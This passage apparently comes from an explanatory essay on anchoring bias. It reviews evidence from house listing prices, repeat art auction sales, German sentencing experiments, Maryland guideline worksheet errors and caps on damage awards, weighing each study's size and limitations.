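Missing information about the houses probably doesn't explain the gap. If some houses had good views that the data didn't record, their owners would ask for more and get more, so the listing price would seem to affect the sale price more than it did. Patient sellers who ask a high price and wait for a generous buyer would distort the result in the same way. Bucchianeri and Minson report additional analyses suggesting that neither hidden quality nor the seller's motivation is likely to account for their result. If either did contribute, the true effect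 would be smaller than $117 to $163.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. The Tucson agents gave an opinion about one house and lost nothing by giving a high figure. A buyer who finds a house overpriced can view another. An analysis of Danish sales from 1992 to 2016, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *How This Psychological Effect Skews Home Prices*, found that homes listed above market prices take longer to sell. An inflated price might therefore strongly influence the people who view the house but reduce their number, and the two effects could nearly cancel out. The seller may also have to lower the price before anyone makes an offer, and the eventual buyer may have paid little attention to the original figure. The sales data are therefore good evidence that over-pricing earns sellers very little, but not that individual buyers resist anchoring.

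The effect was particularly strong in areas with more foreclosures or seriously overdue mortgages. This may be because distressed sales make neighbouring prices a poor guide to value, so buyers have less evidence to weigh against the listing price. They would then have good reason to rely more on the listing price, so the stronger effect doesn't necessarily mean that they were more biased.

### Earlier sale prices

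A seller can choose almost any listing price, but the last sale price of a house or painting is a matter of record, and it is also evidence of quality. If a painting sold for more than similar works ten years ago, it may well have some merit that its size, date and signature don't capture, and that merit should raise its price today too. A correlation between past and present prices therefore doesn't prove anchoring.

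Economists have used art auctions to separate the two, relying on the fact that the art market rises and falls while a painting stays the same. They first predict a price from the artist, the size and other recorded features, together with the general level of prices at the time. Then they fit this equation, with all prices in logarithms:

current price = predicted price now + a × (past price − predicted price now) + b × (past price − predicted price then)

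The last term captures hidden quality, because it compares the painting with similar works sold in the same market. The middle term captures the pull of the old price itself. (The full version also allows for the time between sales.)

For example, suppose two paintings are each expected to fetch $100,000 today. One last sold for $150,000 in a boom and the other for $70,000 in a slump. Both prices exactly matched those of similar works at the time, so neither painting has shown any hidden quality and the last term is zero for both. If *a* is also zero, each should now sell for about $100,000. If *a* is 0.7, the first should sell for about $133,000 and the second for about $78,000.

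For Impressionist and modern paintings auctioned in London and New York between 1980 and 1990, the estimate of *a* was 0.71, so a past price 10 percent above the current prediction went with a current price about 7 percent higher. For contemporary art sold in London between 1982 and 1994, the estimate was only 0.12, which could easily be chance, but it rose to 0.50 for works that came back to auction within three and a half years. The estimates that auction houses published before each sale also followed past prices. These were unbiased forecasts of the final price, so the experts may have been anchored themselves or may have anticipated what bidders would do.

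This is stronger evidence of error than the Tucson experiment, because we know how much weight the number deserves. The part of a past price that reflects a boom long since over is irrelevant to the painting's value, so bidders should give it no weight, yet they seem to have given it a good deal. (A bidder who expects to resell to other anchored bidders would have a reason to consider it.) The past price is also a true number that anyone can check. Sellers have an obvious motive to mention what they paid if they bought at the peak, and to leave it out if they bought in a slump. This choice matters less at art auctions, where buyers, sellers and auctioneers generally know the previous price.

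The samples were small, though, with 76 Impressionist and modern works and 34 contemporary ones that sold twice. The result also disappeared in one check, which allowed tastes for each Impressionist or modern artist to change over time and converted past prices to current market levels. The economists cautiously took this to mean that bidders anchor on the old recorded price rather than its equivalent in today's market. But because the check changed two things at once, shifting tastes might also explain part of the original result.

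Past prices can also matter because of loss aversion. A seller who paid $150,000 for a painting may refuse to take less because she doesn't want to make a loss, even if she has a realistic idea of what it is worth. *Loss aversion and anchoring in commercial real estate pricing* (2013) finds that loss aversion plays a major role in the pricing of commercial property. In the art data, the past price had a similar influence whether it was above or below the current prediction, which fits anchoring better than loss aversion. However, few of the works had lost value, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

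*Anchoring on Historical Round Number Reference Points* (Wiltermuth, Gubler and Pierce, 2022) uses listing data from the Wasatch Front in Utah to study homes that sold more than once. Sellers raised their prices disproportionately when the earlier price had reached a round number such as $350,000. If the earlier price mattered only as evidence of quality, a house that had sold for $351,000 should now be worth slightly more than one that had sold for $349,000, and the difference should be about the same as between $349,000 and $347,000. In an early version of the analysis, which covered more than 13,000 repeat sales, owners who had paid just under a multiple of $10,000 later listed and sold their homes for about 1.3 percent less, or just over $2,000, than owners of comparable homes who had paid the round figure or slightly more.

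The comparison works only if houses just above and just below a round number are otherwise alike, and they weren't quite. Houses just above $110,000, $120,000 and $150,000, for example, were on average nearly 90 square feet larger than those just below. Wiltermuth and colleagues controlled for size, location, number of rooms and many other features, including words in the advertisements such as "stunning" and "handyman", so the size difference alone is unlikely to explain the jump. Differences they didn't control for could still explain part of it.

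An effect of $2,000 is also hard to reconcile with Bucchianeri and Minson's $117 to $163. If the listing price affects the sale price so little, the round number can't have worked mainly by leading owners to list their homes for more. Perhaps owners who had paid $350,000 were also slower to accept a low offer. The two studies cover different states and periods, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with anchoring.

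### Whether expertise protects

Most of the Tucson agents had been selling property for several years, but they were still susceptible to anchoring. The later comparison of agents with undergraduates did find a lower anchoring index among the agents, 67 percent against 86 percent, which suggests that expertise provides some protection.

A lower index doesn't necessarily mean less error, though, since agents also have less reason than students to rely on the list price. If the right weight were 30 percent for the agents and 80 percent for the students, the agents would have exceeded it by 37 percentage points and the students by only 6, so the experts would be the more biased group. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who become estate agents may also differ from undergraduates in age, confidence and many other ways, so the comparison can't show that experience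 caused the difference.

Randomly assigning people to training avoids this second problem. Mayer's *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments, with 567 participants in total, in which some participants trained on a perceptual estimation task before they saw any anchors. The trained participants anchored less than the untrained ones. Earlier studies had variously found that experts anchor less than novices, about as much, or more, so this is useful evidence that expertise can reduce anchoring. Mayer goes further and calls expertise a strong inhibitor of anchoring effects. That may be true of perceptual estimates, but valuing a house involves weighing many features, and an agent never finds out what most of the houses she views are "really" worth.

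Both experiments also varied whether the anchor was relevant. Mayer expected relevant anchors to have more influence, but the results were inconclusive. For true numbers, the effect of relevance matters more than the overall reduction, because a skilled valuer needs to tell good evidence from arbitrary anchors. Someone who has learned to give every number less weight will do better with arbitrary anchors but may do worse with good evidence.

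Experts may be better than amateurs at noticing when a number is more precise than anyone's knowledge could justify. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision in Price Decisions*, more precise asking prices anchor amateurs more strongly, but a very precise one can backfire with experts. Its example is a house listed at €978,781.63. An estate agent knows that nobody can value a house to the cent, so the extra digits may make her trust the price less. It is unclear whether experts react this way because they know about house prices, because they have experience of negotiating, or both.

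The evidence on market experience is also mixed. *Anchoring on Historical Round Number Reference Points* reports that market forces only partly reduce the distortion at round numbers, but the experience of the person setting the value seems to make a difference. But in commercial property, *Loss aversion and anchoring in commercial real estate pricing* finds that more experienced investors are at least as loss averse as others. Knowing the market well may help an investor estimate what a building is worth without making her any more willing to sell it for less than she paid.

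## Prison sentences: prosecutors' demands and guideline ranges

At the end of a German criminal trial, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each ask for a particular sentence before the judge decides. A prosecutor's demand is much like a listing price, since it comes from someone who knows the case well and wants a particular result. We can compare a listing price with what the house eventually sells for, but nobody can look up the correct sentence for a crime. To say that a demand moved a judge too far, we need another standard, such as the sentence she would have chosen from the evidence and the law alone, or the sentences other judges give for the same conduct.

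Those two standards can conflict. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of sentencing experiments, reports that experienced judges who read the same rape case chose anything from acquittal to five and a half years in prison. Such wide disagreement gives a judge some reason to doubt her first impression. A demand from a lawyer who has handled many such cases might move her away from that impression but closer to what her colleagues would decide.

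### The German experiments

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran the best-known experiments. Most of their participants were German judges, prosecutors or junior lawyers. Participants read a case file with statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses, along with expert opinions and the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a sentencing demand, usually said whether it was too high or too low, and chose a sentence.

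In experiments that Englich and Mussweiler published in 2001, the prosecutor in a rape case demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Participants who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences, even when the demand came from a first-year computer science student.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported three more experiments in 2006. In one, a journalist asked some judges whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and others whether it would be higher or lower than three. The other two concerned a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience saw a demand of three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. Some of them might not have believed this, so in the last experiment junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which were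 loaded to give three or nine, and wrote it on their questionnaires. The higher number led to longer sentences in all three experiments. Afterwards, 79 percent of the junior lawyers said that the dice had been irrelevant to their decision.

These experiments were small, a fact many retellings omit. The sample sizes and effects in the table come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues. The effect is Cohen's d, which is nearly the same measure as Hedges' g.

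| Experiments | Numbers compared | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's demand (2001) | 12 or 34 months | 19, 44, 16 | 1.58, 0.58, 0.92 |
| Prosecutor's demand, with a reply from the defence (2005) | 12 or 34 months | 42, 42 | 1.25, 1.06 |
| Shout from a spectator (2005) | "Set him free" or five years | 90, 84 | 0.92, 0.16 |
| Journalist's question, random demand, dice (2006) | 1 or 3 years; 3 or 9 months | 42, 39, 52 | 0.83, 0.71, 0.80 |

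With 16 people split into two equal groups, a difference has to exceed about one standard deviation to pass the usual test of significance. If journals mostly print significant results, small published experiments will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect. The 95 percent confidence interval includes zero for two of the three experiments from 2001. The three from 2006 are more convincing when pooled. Their average d, weighted by sample size, is about 0.78, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.1. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that average, but pooling published results can't correct for unpublished ones.

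Bystranowski and colleagues call for replications of the original studies. The closest to a large replication is a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, reported in Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), *Combined Anchoring*. A higher demand from the prosecutor raised the sentences they gave by about 0.6 standard deviations. This supports the finding that real demands influence sentences, but it doesn't test the dice result, because none of the demands were random.

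It may also matter that Englich and her colleagues usually asked whether the demand was too high or too low, a question real judges don't have to answer. According to Imhoff and Nickolaus, the spectator's shouts had no effect on participants who weren't asked to evaluate them, which presumably accounts for the 0.16 in the table. Across all the legal experiments that compared a high number with a low one, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of 1.06 with the question and 0.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In experiments that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, the question made no difference. So the question probably isn't necessary for anchoring in court, but a judge may well find it easier to disregard a heckler than the experiments with the question suggest.

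### Whether informative demands pull harder

If judges weighed numbers by how informative they are, an experienced prosecutor's demand would influence them a good deal more than a roll of the dice, which would have no effect. Bystranowski and colleagues used 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students, to test whether relevance matters. They classed numbers from journalists, hecklers and unrelated cases as irrelevant. Numbers from a party to the case, such as a prosecutor's demand, were "potentially relevant", and numbers that judges had good legal or factual reason to use were relevant.

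| Kind of number | Effect compared with no number (d) | Effect of high compared with low (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Potentially relevant | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The differences in the first column go in the expected direction but are tiny and not statistically significant. The differences in the second column aren't significant either, and that column's figure for relevant numbers is based on only two results.

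On average, seeing a number moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with a control group. Decisions made after seeing high and low numbers differed by 0.91 standard deviations. Both averages are probably too high, because small studies with weak results seemed to be missing. When Bystranowski and colleagues added estimated results for the missing studies, the averages fell to 0.40 and 0.62. These corrected figures are rough, because the method assumes that results are spread symmetrically around the average and works poorly when true effects differ between studies, as they clearly do here.

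The effect size d depends on how far apart the demands are as well as on the weight people give them, so these results don't show that judges can hardly tell good numbers from bad. If everyone gives a demand a weight of 0.3, demands 10 months apart will separate the two groups' average sentences by 3 months, and demands 20 months apart will separate them by 6. With the same spread of sentences, d doubles although the weight hasn't changed. The experiments with irrelevant numbers may have used more extreme ones. To compare weights, an experimenter has to show people the same numbers and change only their source.

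Gloeckner and Englich (2015), in *When Relevance Matters*, varied the relevance of anchors in two sentencing experiments. They report that high anchors influenced sentences more when they were relevant. Relevance made no such difference for low anchors, which only the second experiment tested.

Later accounts of these experiments differ. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite them as evidence that clearly irrelevant anchors had no effect. But for the second experiment, Bystranowski and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones, each from 44 people. When they compare each anchor with a control group instead, high irrelevant anchors had a slightly larger effect than high relevant ones in both experiments, the reverse of what Gloeckner and Englich report. Their method of recalculating the effects might explain the mismatch. Two experiments of this size aren't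 enough to establish how much relevance matters.

If the ratio of 0.74 to 1.49 is about right, people do respond to relevance, since a relevant demand would move them twice as far as a random one. But the random demand, which should get no weight, would still have half as much influence. If a real prosecutor's demand has the same automatic effect as a random one, plus a further effect because of what it reveals, roughly half its influence would be hard to justify. The two effects may not simply add up, however. Someone who would otherwise ignore the prosecutor's reasoning could follow the demand only because of the automatic effect, and choose a better sentence as a result.

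Professional training seems to offer little protection. Bystranowski and colleagues found effects of 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people compared with control groups, and 0.84 and 0.94 when comparing high numbers with low ones. Neither difference between professionals and lay people was significant, and the professional group included 244 law students. In one of the German experiments, specialists in criminal law were much more confident in their sentences than other judges, but the anchor influenced them just as much. Englich reports that judges' confidence was unrelated to how much the anchor influenced them. A judge's assurance that a demand hasn't influenced her is therefore weak evidence.

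### When the defence names its own number

The meta-analysis gives contradictory evidence on whether a counter-anchor, in this case a low demand from the other side, weakens the effect of a high demand. In experiments with a control group, the main number had an effect of 0.63 on its own and 0.40 with a counter-anchor, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. In experiments comparing high and low numbers, the effect was 0.84 without a counter-anchor and 1.18 with one, though this difference could easily be chance. Both comparisons are between different studies, with different cases and demands, and only 18 of the results involve a counter-anchor.

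Imhoff and Nickolaus tested it in a single experiment. Their law students read about a man who visited his partner unannounced, found her kissing another man in a bar and hit the man over the head with a bottle, killing him. The students had police, medical and witness reports, both closing speeches and the relevant law, and nobody asked them to evaluate the demands. The table gives the demands and the average sentences in months.

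| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Midpoint | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 90 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 114 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 90 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

When the prosecution asked for 48 more months and the defence's demand stayed at 75 months, the average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months. It fell by 17 to 18 months when the defence asked for 48 fewer months and the prosecution's demand stayed at 153. Imhoff and Nickolaus estimate that each extra month the prosecution demanded added 0.29 months to the sentence, compared with 0.37 for each extra month the defence demanded. The order of the speeches made no detectable difference.

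These estimates can serve as weights in the formula for combining numbers, extended to two quoted figures. The two demands together got about two thirds of the weight, and the students' own reading of the file got the remaining third. The averages then imply that students given no demands would have chosen about 90 months, but there was no such group to check this against. If the estimate is right, the demands in the top row hardly changed the average sentence, because they lay on either side of 90 months.

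Individual sentences varied a good deal around the average, however, and varied more when the two demands were further apart. With demands of 105 and 75 months, the standard deviation was 14 or 21 months, depending on the order of the speeches. With demands of 153 and 27 months, it was 28 to 31. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that most students followed either the prosecution or the defence instead of averaging the two demands. A counter-anchor can therefore bring the average sentence back to where it would have been and still leave an individual defendant worse off, because he is sentenced by one judge, who may follow the prosecution.

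Earlier experiments did find that order mattered. Englich describes one, using a rape case, in which judges gave lower sentences when they heard the defence's demand first. In another, on the shoplifting case, the defence always asked for one month and the prosecution for three or nine. The prosecution's demand affected sentences only when it came first. Imhoff and Nickolaus's result deserves more trust, because their experiment was large and they had registered their predictions. Their students could reread either demand, which may have weakened any effect of order, but German judges also take notes and have both numbers in front of them when they decide.

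Order could still matter in a way this experiment couldn't detect, because Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote both demands themselves, whereas a real defence lawyer usually hears the prosecutor's demand before making her own. In 2005, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked lawyers to play the defence in the rape case after a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months. The lawyers recommended higher sentences for their own client after the higher demand, and none said they had been trying to accommodate the prosecutor. The experimenters then showed each recommendation, with the prosecutor's demand that had preceded it, to judges and prosecutors, who decided the sentence. Most of the prosecutor's influence on the sentence came through the defence's recommendation.

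The law students' weights show roughly how large this indirect influence could be. Suppose the prosecutor asks for 10 months more, and the defence lawyer raises her own demand by 3 months (an invented figure) in response. The prosecutor's increase adds 2.9 months to the sentence directly, and the defence lawyer's increase adds another 1.1, so the total influence is almost 40 percent larger than the direct influence. A defence lawyer could prevent this by settling on her number before she hears the prosecutor's, even if the order of the speeches stays the same.

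Englich also reports a test of whether good arguments have the same effect as a counter-anchor. Some participants read the three defence arguments in the shoplifting case that experienced judges had rated strongest, and others read the three rated weakest. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but their sentences were affected by the prosecutor's demand and not by the quality of the arguments. This is more troubling than the demand's influence alone. A judge who is unsure of the right sentence can reasonably defer to a prosecutor, but it is hard to see why she should recognise a good argument and then give it no weight.

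### Errors in Maryland's guideline worksheets

All these participants knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answer. Records of real trials show that sentences rise with prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors ask for more in worse cases, which judges would punish more severely anyway. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) avoided this problem by studying cases in Maryland, where some judges were accidentally given the wrong guideline range.

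Maryland's sentencing guidelines recommend a range for each sentence. Someone, usually a lawyer or a probation agent, fills in a worksheet that scores the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. That person uses the two scores to find a cell in a printed grid and copies down the lowest and highest recommended sentences. The judge sees the range but doesn't have to follow it or explain why she hasn't. Fewer than half of sentences fall within it.

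Bushway and colleagues recalculated the guideline ranges for 17,052 men aged 18 to 35, each sentenced on a single count between 2001 and 2004. They checked the discrepancies against the original worksheets and found mistakes in 1,714 cases, or 10 percent. In almost all of these, somebody had copied the range wrongly from the grid. Few people noticed the mistakes. A Baltimore public defender remembered spotting about one a year, and complained that his copy of the worksheet, the last of six sheets of contact paper, was often hard to read.

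They took the midpoint of each range as the recommendation and split it into the correct worksheet figure and the months somebody had added or left out by mistake. Then they estimated how much each part changed the sentence, holding constant the type of lawyer, the court, the defendant's age and race, and whether there was a plea bargain. The table gives the number of days the sentence changed for each month of the recommendation.

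| Offence | Month correctly recommended | Month added by mistake | Month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | +11.8 | +6.1 | −6.7 |
| Violence | +21.5 | +12.6 | −21.7 |
| Property | +13.0 | +0.5 (could be chance) | −2.1 (could be chance) |

Longer recommendations, when correct, go with longer sentences for two reasons. The judge may be following the number, or she may have judged for herself that the crime was serious, as the guideline's writers did. Only the first reason applies to months added by mistake. If two drug dealers with the same record and offence should both have a recommendation of 24 months, but someone reads the wrong cell of the table and writes 36 for one of them, nothing about his crime justifies the extra year. If he then gets a longer sentence than the other man, the mistaken number must have caused it. At 6.1 days for each mistaken month, the error would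 add about 73 days to his sentence on average.

In drug cases, the number itself thus accounts for roughly half the relation between recommendations and sentences. Six days per month is a weight of about 0.2. The average low error was about 18 months, and Bushway and colleagues say that an error of this size cut sentences by nearly 8 months. The estimates in the table imply a smaller reduction in drug cases, about 4 months, and a larger one in cases of violence, more than 12 months.

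All this depends on the mistakes being accidental. Simple carelessness explains the pattern better than the most plausible alternative, which is that lawyers sometimes agreed on a sentence and then wrote down a range to match. One finding fits the second explanation: plea bargains were more common when the recommendation was too high (80 percent of cases) than when the worksheet was correct (71 percent). But if the mistakes reflected agreements, sentences should have followed them closely, and in drug cases judges gave them only half the weight of a correct recommendation. Judges did follow low errors in full when the offence was violent, but the effect was smaller in violent cases that ended in a plea bargain, about 14 days per month, and secret agreements should have made it larger.

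For property offences, the estimate for added months is close to zero and fairly precise, but the estimate for missing months is so imprecise that an effect as large as the one in drug cases remains possible. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges have seen so many property cases in the lower courts that they don't need the worksheet. That would fit the finding that people anchor less when they have more knowledge of their own. It would also explain why the number has a larger effect in violent cases, which are rarer and have a more complicated worksheet, but other differences between the offences could be responsible.

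Defendants were harmed less than their sentences suggest, because parole boards decide when many prisoners leave. Among drug offenders whose time in prison could be traced, a mistaken extra month added about 3 days to the time they served. Bushway and colleagues found no clear effect on time served for violent or property offences.

### Why a reasonable judge would follow a mistake

None of this proves that Maryland's judges relied too much on the worksheet. Nine in ten worksheets were correct, and the prosecutor and the defence lawyer were both supposed to have agreed on the final version. Even a careful judge who trusts such a document will follow it when it is wrong, because she can't disregard only the incorrect recommendations without already knowing which ones they are.

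The 6 days therefore measure how much judges relied on the number, not how much they should have. They may understate that reliance. If judges noticed and ignored half of the mistakes, the average of 6 days would mean that the unnoticed mistakes had an effect of 12 days per month, the same as a correct recommendation.

Judges could have found many of these mistakes, though. The scores were on the worksheet in front of them, and checking the range meant looking up one cell in a grid. On average, a judge would have had to check ten worksheets to find one mistake. Half of all mistakes moved the recommendation by about 11 months or more, and a few minutes of checking is worthwhile to avoid adding several months to someone's sentence. If people should adjust further when more is at stake, the most defensible criticism of the judges is that they didn't check the number, rather than that they gave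 it weight.

Nobody chose the worksheet errors to influence a judge, so the study does not cover error from selective quotation. Checking worksheets would not fix the problem of a correct number that somebody had picked from several correct ones, and guidelines also contain numbers picked this way.

### A guideline's starting point

A sentencing commission can describe the usual punishment with several true figures. In Maryland's data on nearly 10,000 drug cases, the average sentence was 529 days, but about 45 percent of the sentences had a length of zero. The average for offenders who went to prison was 952 days. If a judge gives the average she is told a weight of 0.2, as Maryland's judges did with mistaken recommendations in drug cases, the choice between these two averages changes her sentence by 85 days.

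Both averages are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A judge deciding whether to imprison someone needs to know how many offenders don't go to prison. If she has already decided on prison, the 952-day average is the better comparison. A guideline, or a prosecutor quoting from it, may give only one average, and the judge may then use it for the wrong decision.

Guidelines also have to set a starting point for the judge. Suppose burglary sentences have ranged from 6 to 60 months, with 20 typical (all invented figures). The commission can tell judges to start from the minimum and add time for whatever makes the crime worse, to start from the maximum and subtract, or to start from the typical sentence and move in either direction. All three rules are based on the same past sentences, and a judge with unlimited patience and no anchoring would reach the same result with any of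 them.

Now take a judge whose own view of the case is 26 months, and who gives the starting point a weight of 0.2:

| Starting point | Her sentence |
|---|---|
| Minimum, 6 months | 22.0 months |
| Typical case, 20 months | 24.8 months |
| Maximum, 60 months | 32.8 months |

The defendant's sentence differs by almost 11 months between the lowest and highest starting points, although the judge has learned nothing new about him. Starting from the typical case distorts her sentences least, because it is closest to most of the sentences she will have to give. But "typical" can mean the average or the median (the middle value when all cases are in order). For correctly completed Maryland worksheets, the average recommendation was 45 months, while Bushway and colleagues put the median at 24 months. The average is higher because a few very long recommendations raise it.

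The calculation assumes that a minimum influences judges as strongly as a recommendation, which may not be true. A judge who reads "at least 6 months" knows that the sentence should usually be higher, so she knows which way to adjust. Some evidence suggests that knowing the direction isn't enough to prevent anchoring. Legal caps on damages also state only a limit, yet Bystranowski and colleagues found them to be among the strongest anchors, based on just five results. It would be better to give judges the same case and the same table of past sentences, and vary only which of the three starting points they are told to use.

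Unlike a prosecutor choosing a demand, a commission sets its starting point before anyone knows who the defendant will be, so it can't favour one side in a particular case. But its choice applies to every case. If a high starting point makes sentences a month too long on average, the defence can't respond with a better comparison, because the whole court is using the same guidelines.

### Deciding before seeing the range

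Mark Bennett, a former US federal judge, has proposed that judges decide on a sentence before they look at the guideline range. They would then consult the range and could change their minds. Research on advice indirectly supports the idea, since people who write down an estimate before hearing someone else's tend to stay close to their own. Judges were not asked to do this in any of the German experiments described here.

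The clearest benefit of writing down a sentence before seeing the guideline range is that it leaves a record. If a judge writes down 26 months, sees a recommendation of 40 and settles on 34, she and any court that reviews her decision can see how far the range moved her, and she can be asked to explain why. As with the lender's valuation, a judgement formed without the number can also serve as a check on it. A big gap between her first figure and the recommendation would give her a reason to check the worksheet, which in Maryland might have exposed many of the mistakes, particularly the large ones.

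The main objection to having judges decide before they see the recommendation is that guidelines exist partly because judges disagree so much. Suppose two judges would give the same defendant 12 and 48 months, and the correct recommendation is 24. If both give the recommendation a weight of 0.4, their sentences are 16.8 and 38.4 months, about 22 months apart. If deciding first reduces the weight to 0.2, the sentences are 14.4 and 43.2 months, about 29 months apart. The lower weight also reduces the effect of a one-year worksheet error from 4.8 months to 2.4, but only one worksheet in ten is wrong, while the extra disagreement affects every case. A judge's first estimate can also act as an anchor, and if she is unusually harsh, protecting that estimate from outside influence doesn't help the defendant.

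A judge would also struggle to make an estimate that the range hadn't already affected. Around 70 percent of the Maryland cases ended in a plea bargain, and lawyers commonly based their negotiations on the worksheet. By the time such a case reached the judge, the range could have shaped the charge, the prosecutor's demand and the defence's reply. To make an independent estimate, she would have to make it after the evidence but before hearing either side's number, which is difficult if both sides have already agreed on one.

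The proposal is more attractive if the judge uses her first estimate to question the range and doesn't commit herself to resisting it. If her number is far from the guideline's, she could look up the cell again and check whether its starting point is a minimum, an average or the middle of the range. If she finds no problem, she has good reason to move towards the recommendation, perhaps a long way. But writing down 26 months beforehand won't help her discover that an average leaves out sentences of zero. She needs to see how the guideline figure was calculated to find that out.

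## Damage awards: legal caps and awards in earlier cases

A court that holds someone liable for an injury has to decide how much they owe. Medical bills and lost wages determine much of the amount, but there is no bill for pain and suffering or for punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant and deter others. Many legislatures and some courts have therefore set caps on what a judge or jury may award. A cap is a true number that judges have to know, but it should not affect the award in a case worth far less.

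### A limit that raises awards

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested for anchoring in 115 Canadian trial judges and 65 newly elected judges in New York State. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for non-economic losses at $100,000 in 1978 and tied the limit to inflation. Canadian judges know that the cap exists, but probably not the current figure, so the experimenters reminded half of them of the cap and gave its exact amount.

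The judges read about a 31-year-old programmer whom a delivery company's truck had injured four years earlier. A concussion had affected his memory for about a year. He still had a stiff neck, sometimes severe headaches, and a hand that went numb after a few hours at the computer. The company admitted liability and had settled his economic claims, so the only damages left to decide were for pain and suffering. Rachlinski and colleagues expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000. The cap ranged from $332,236 to $367,160, depending on the year of the session.

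| Who mentioned the cap | Median award, no reminder | Median award, reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant (Canada, 2010) | $45,000 (19 judges) | $100,000 (26) |
| Plaintiff (Canada, 2011) | $87,500 (14) | $97,500 (22) |
| Nobody in particular (Canada, 2013) | $55,000 (15) | $60,000 (16) |
| All Canadian judges | $57,500 (48) | $85,000 (64) |
| Nobody in particular (New York) | $100,000 (28) | $250,000 (30) |

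New York has no such cap, so the experimenters told half of the judges there to assume a cap of $750,000. None of the New York judges awarded more than $750,000, but the median award rose by $150,000 with the cap, or 23 percent of the distance to it. The Canadian median moved about a tenth of the distance to the cap.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall Canadian result. The differences between the three versions are harder to interpret, because a different group of judges read each version in a different year. The judges who got no reminder read the same case each year, yet their median award ranged from $45,000 to $87,500.

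Rachlinski and colleagues concede that a defendant who brings up the cap may seem to fear a large award, and judges could have taken this as a sign that the injury was serious. They still think the judges had enough facts to ignore the remark. A judge might also reasonably place a stiff neck on a scale with the cap at the top, but the Canadian judges already knew about the cap and could have done this without a reminder. If an award depends on whether somebody mentions a familiar rule, two people with the same injury will get different amounts, and at least one amount must be wrong. This is better evidence of error than most anchoring experiments provide, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right award.

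Caps can also affect damages they don't limit. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999), in *Anchoring in the Courtroom*, found that caps on punitive damages acted as anchors for both punitive and compensatory awards, and they replicated the result in a second experiment. Compensatory awards should depend on the plaintiff's losses, and a cap on punitive damages is not evidence of those losses.

The size of the cap also affects awards. In *The Effects Of Punitive Damage Limitations And Split-Recovery Statutes*, college students read about a plaintiff who had contracted HIV from a company's blood supply. The punitive damages they could award were capped at $50,000, $300,000 or $5 million, or not capped. Awards rose with the cap, and students with the $5 million cap awarded more than students with no cap. A legislature that sets a high cap to stop a few enormous verdicts could therefore raise many ordinary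 ones.

### What lawyers ask for

Plaintiffs' lawyers often suggest an amount to the jury. In *Time is Money*, an online experiment in which 732 people watched a trial on video, large lump-sum demands led to larger verdicts. Demands of similar size stated as an amount per unit of time did not, but they made people more likely to find for the plaintiff.

An earlier experiment by McAuliff and Bornstein, which Rachlinski and colleagues describe, had a different result for rates. The lawyer requested compensation for two years of pain as $175,000, $7,300 a month or $10 an hour, which all come to about the same total. The lump sum and the hourly rate produced the highest awards. Ten dollars an hour sounds like a modest wage, while $7,300 a month sounds like a good salary. If McAuliff and Bornstein are right, a lawyer can influence jurors without changing the total she asks for.

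Real jurors seem harder to influence. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2011) studied deliberations in 31 cases in which juries awarded damages to 33 plaintiffs. Jurors were often critical of the lawyers' figures. Demands for pain and suffering drew more negative reactions and had less influence than demands based on more objective evidence.

Anchoring research would suggest the opposite, since people usually rely more on a number when they have little evidence of their own. Perhaps jurors can see that a lawyer has a motive to exaggerate and no evidence for her figure. But part of the difference may not come from the demand's influence. If a demand for medical costs and the eventual award are both based on the bills, they will be close even if the jurors ignore the demand. Jurors may also criticise a number and still move towards it. In the German experiment,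 most of the junior lawyers who rolled dice called the dice irrelevant, but they still gave longer sentences after higher rolls.

If suspicion helps jurors resist an anchor, it will help them less when the number comes from the judge. Several proposals for making damages more predictable would have the judge tell jurors what courts awarded in similar cases.

### Three earlier awards

Rachlinski and colleagues tested whether earlier awards could reduce anchoring. They asked 242 Ohio judges to set damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident, and 226 did so. The teacher mentioned in his testimony a television programme in which "a victim like me" had won an award. Some judges read that the award was $150,000, some that it was $10 million, and some saw no amount. All were told that they had ruled the remark irrelevant.

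Half of the judges also read that the case reminded them of a newspaper article about three awards that Ohio appeal courts had upheld. One plaintiff had received $214,000 for a lost thumb, another $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and a third $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage. The medians were:

| | $150,000 mentioned | No amount | $10 million mentioned |
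|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three awards | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| With the three awards | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

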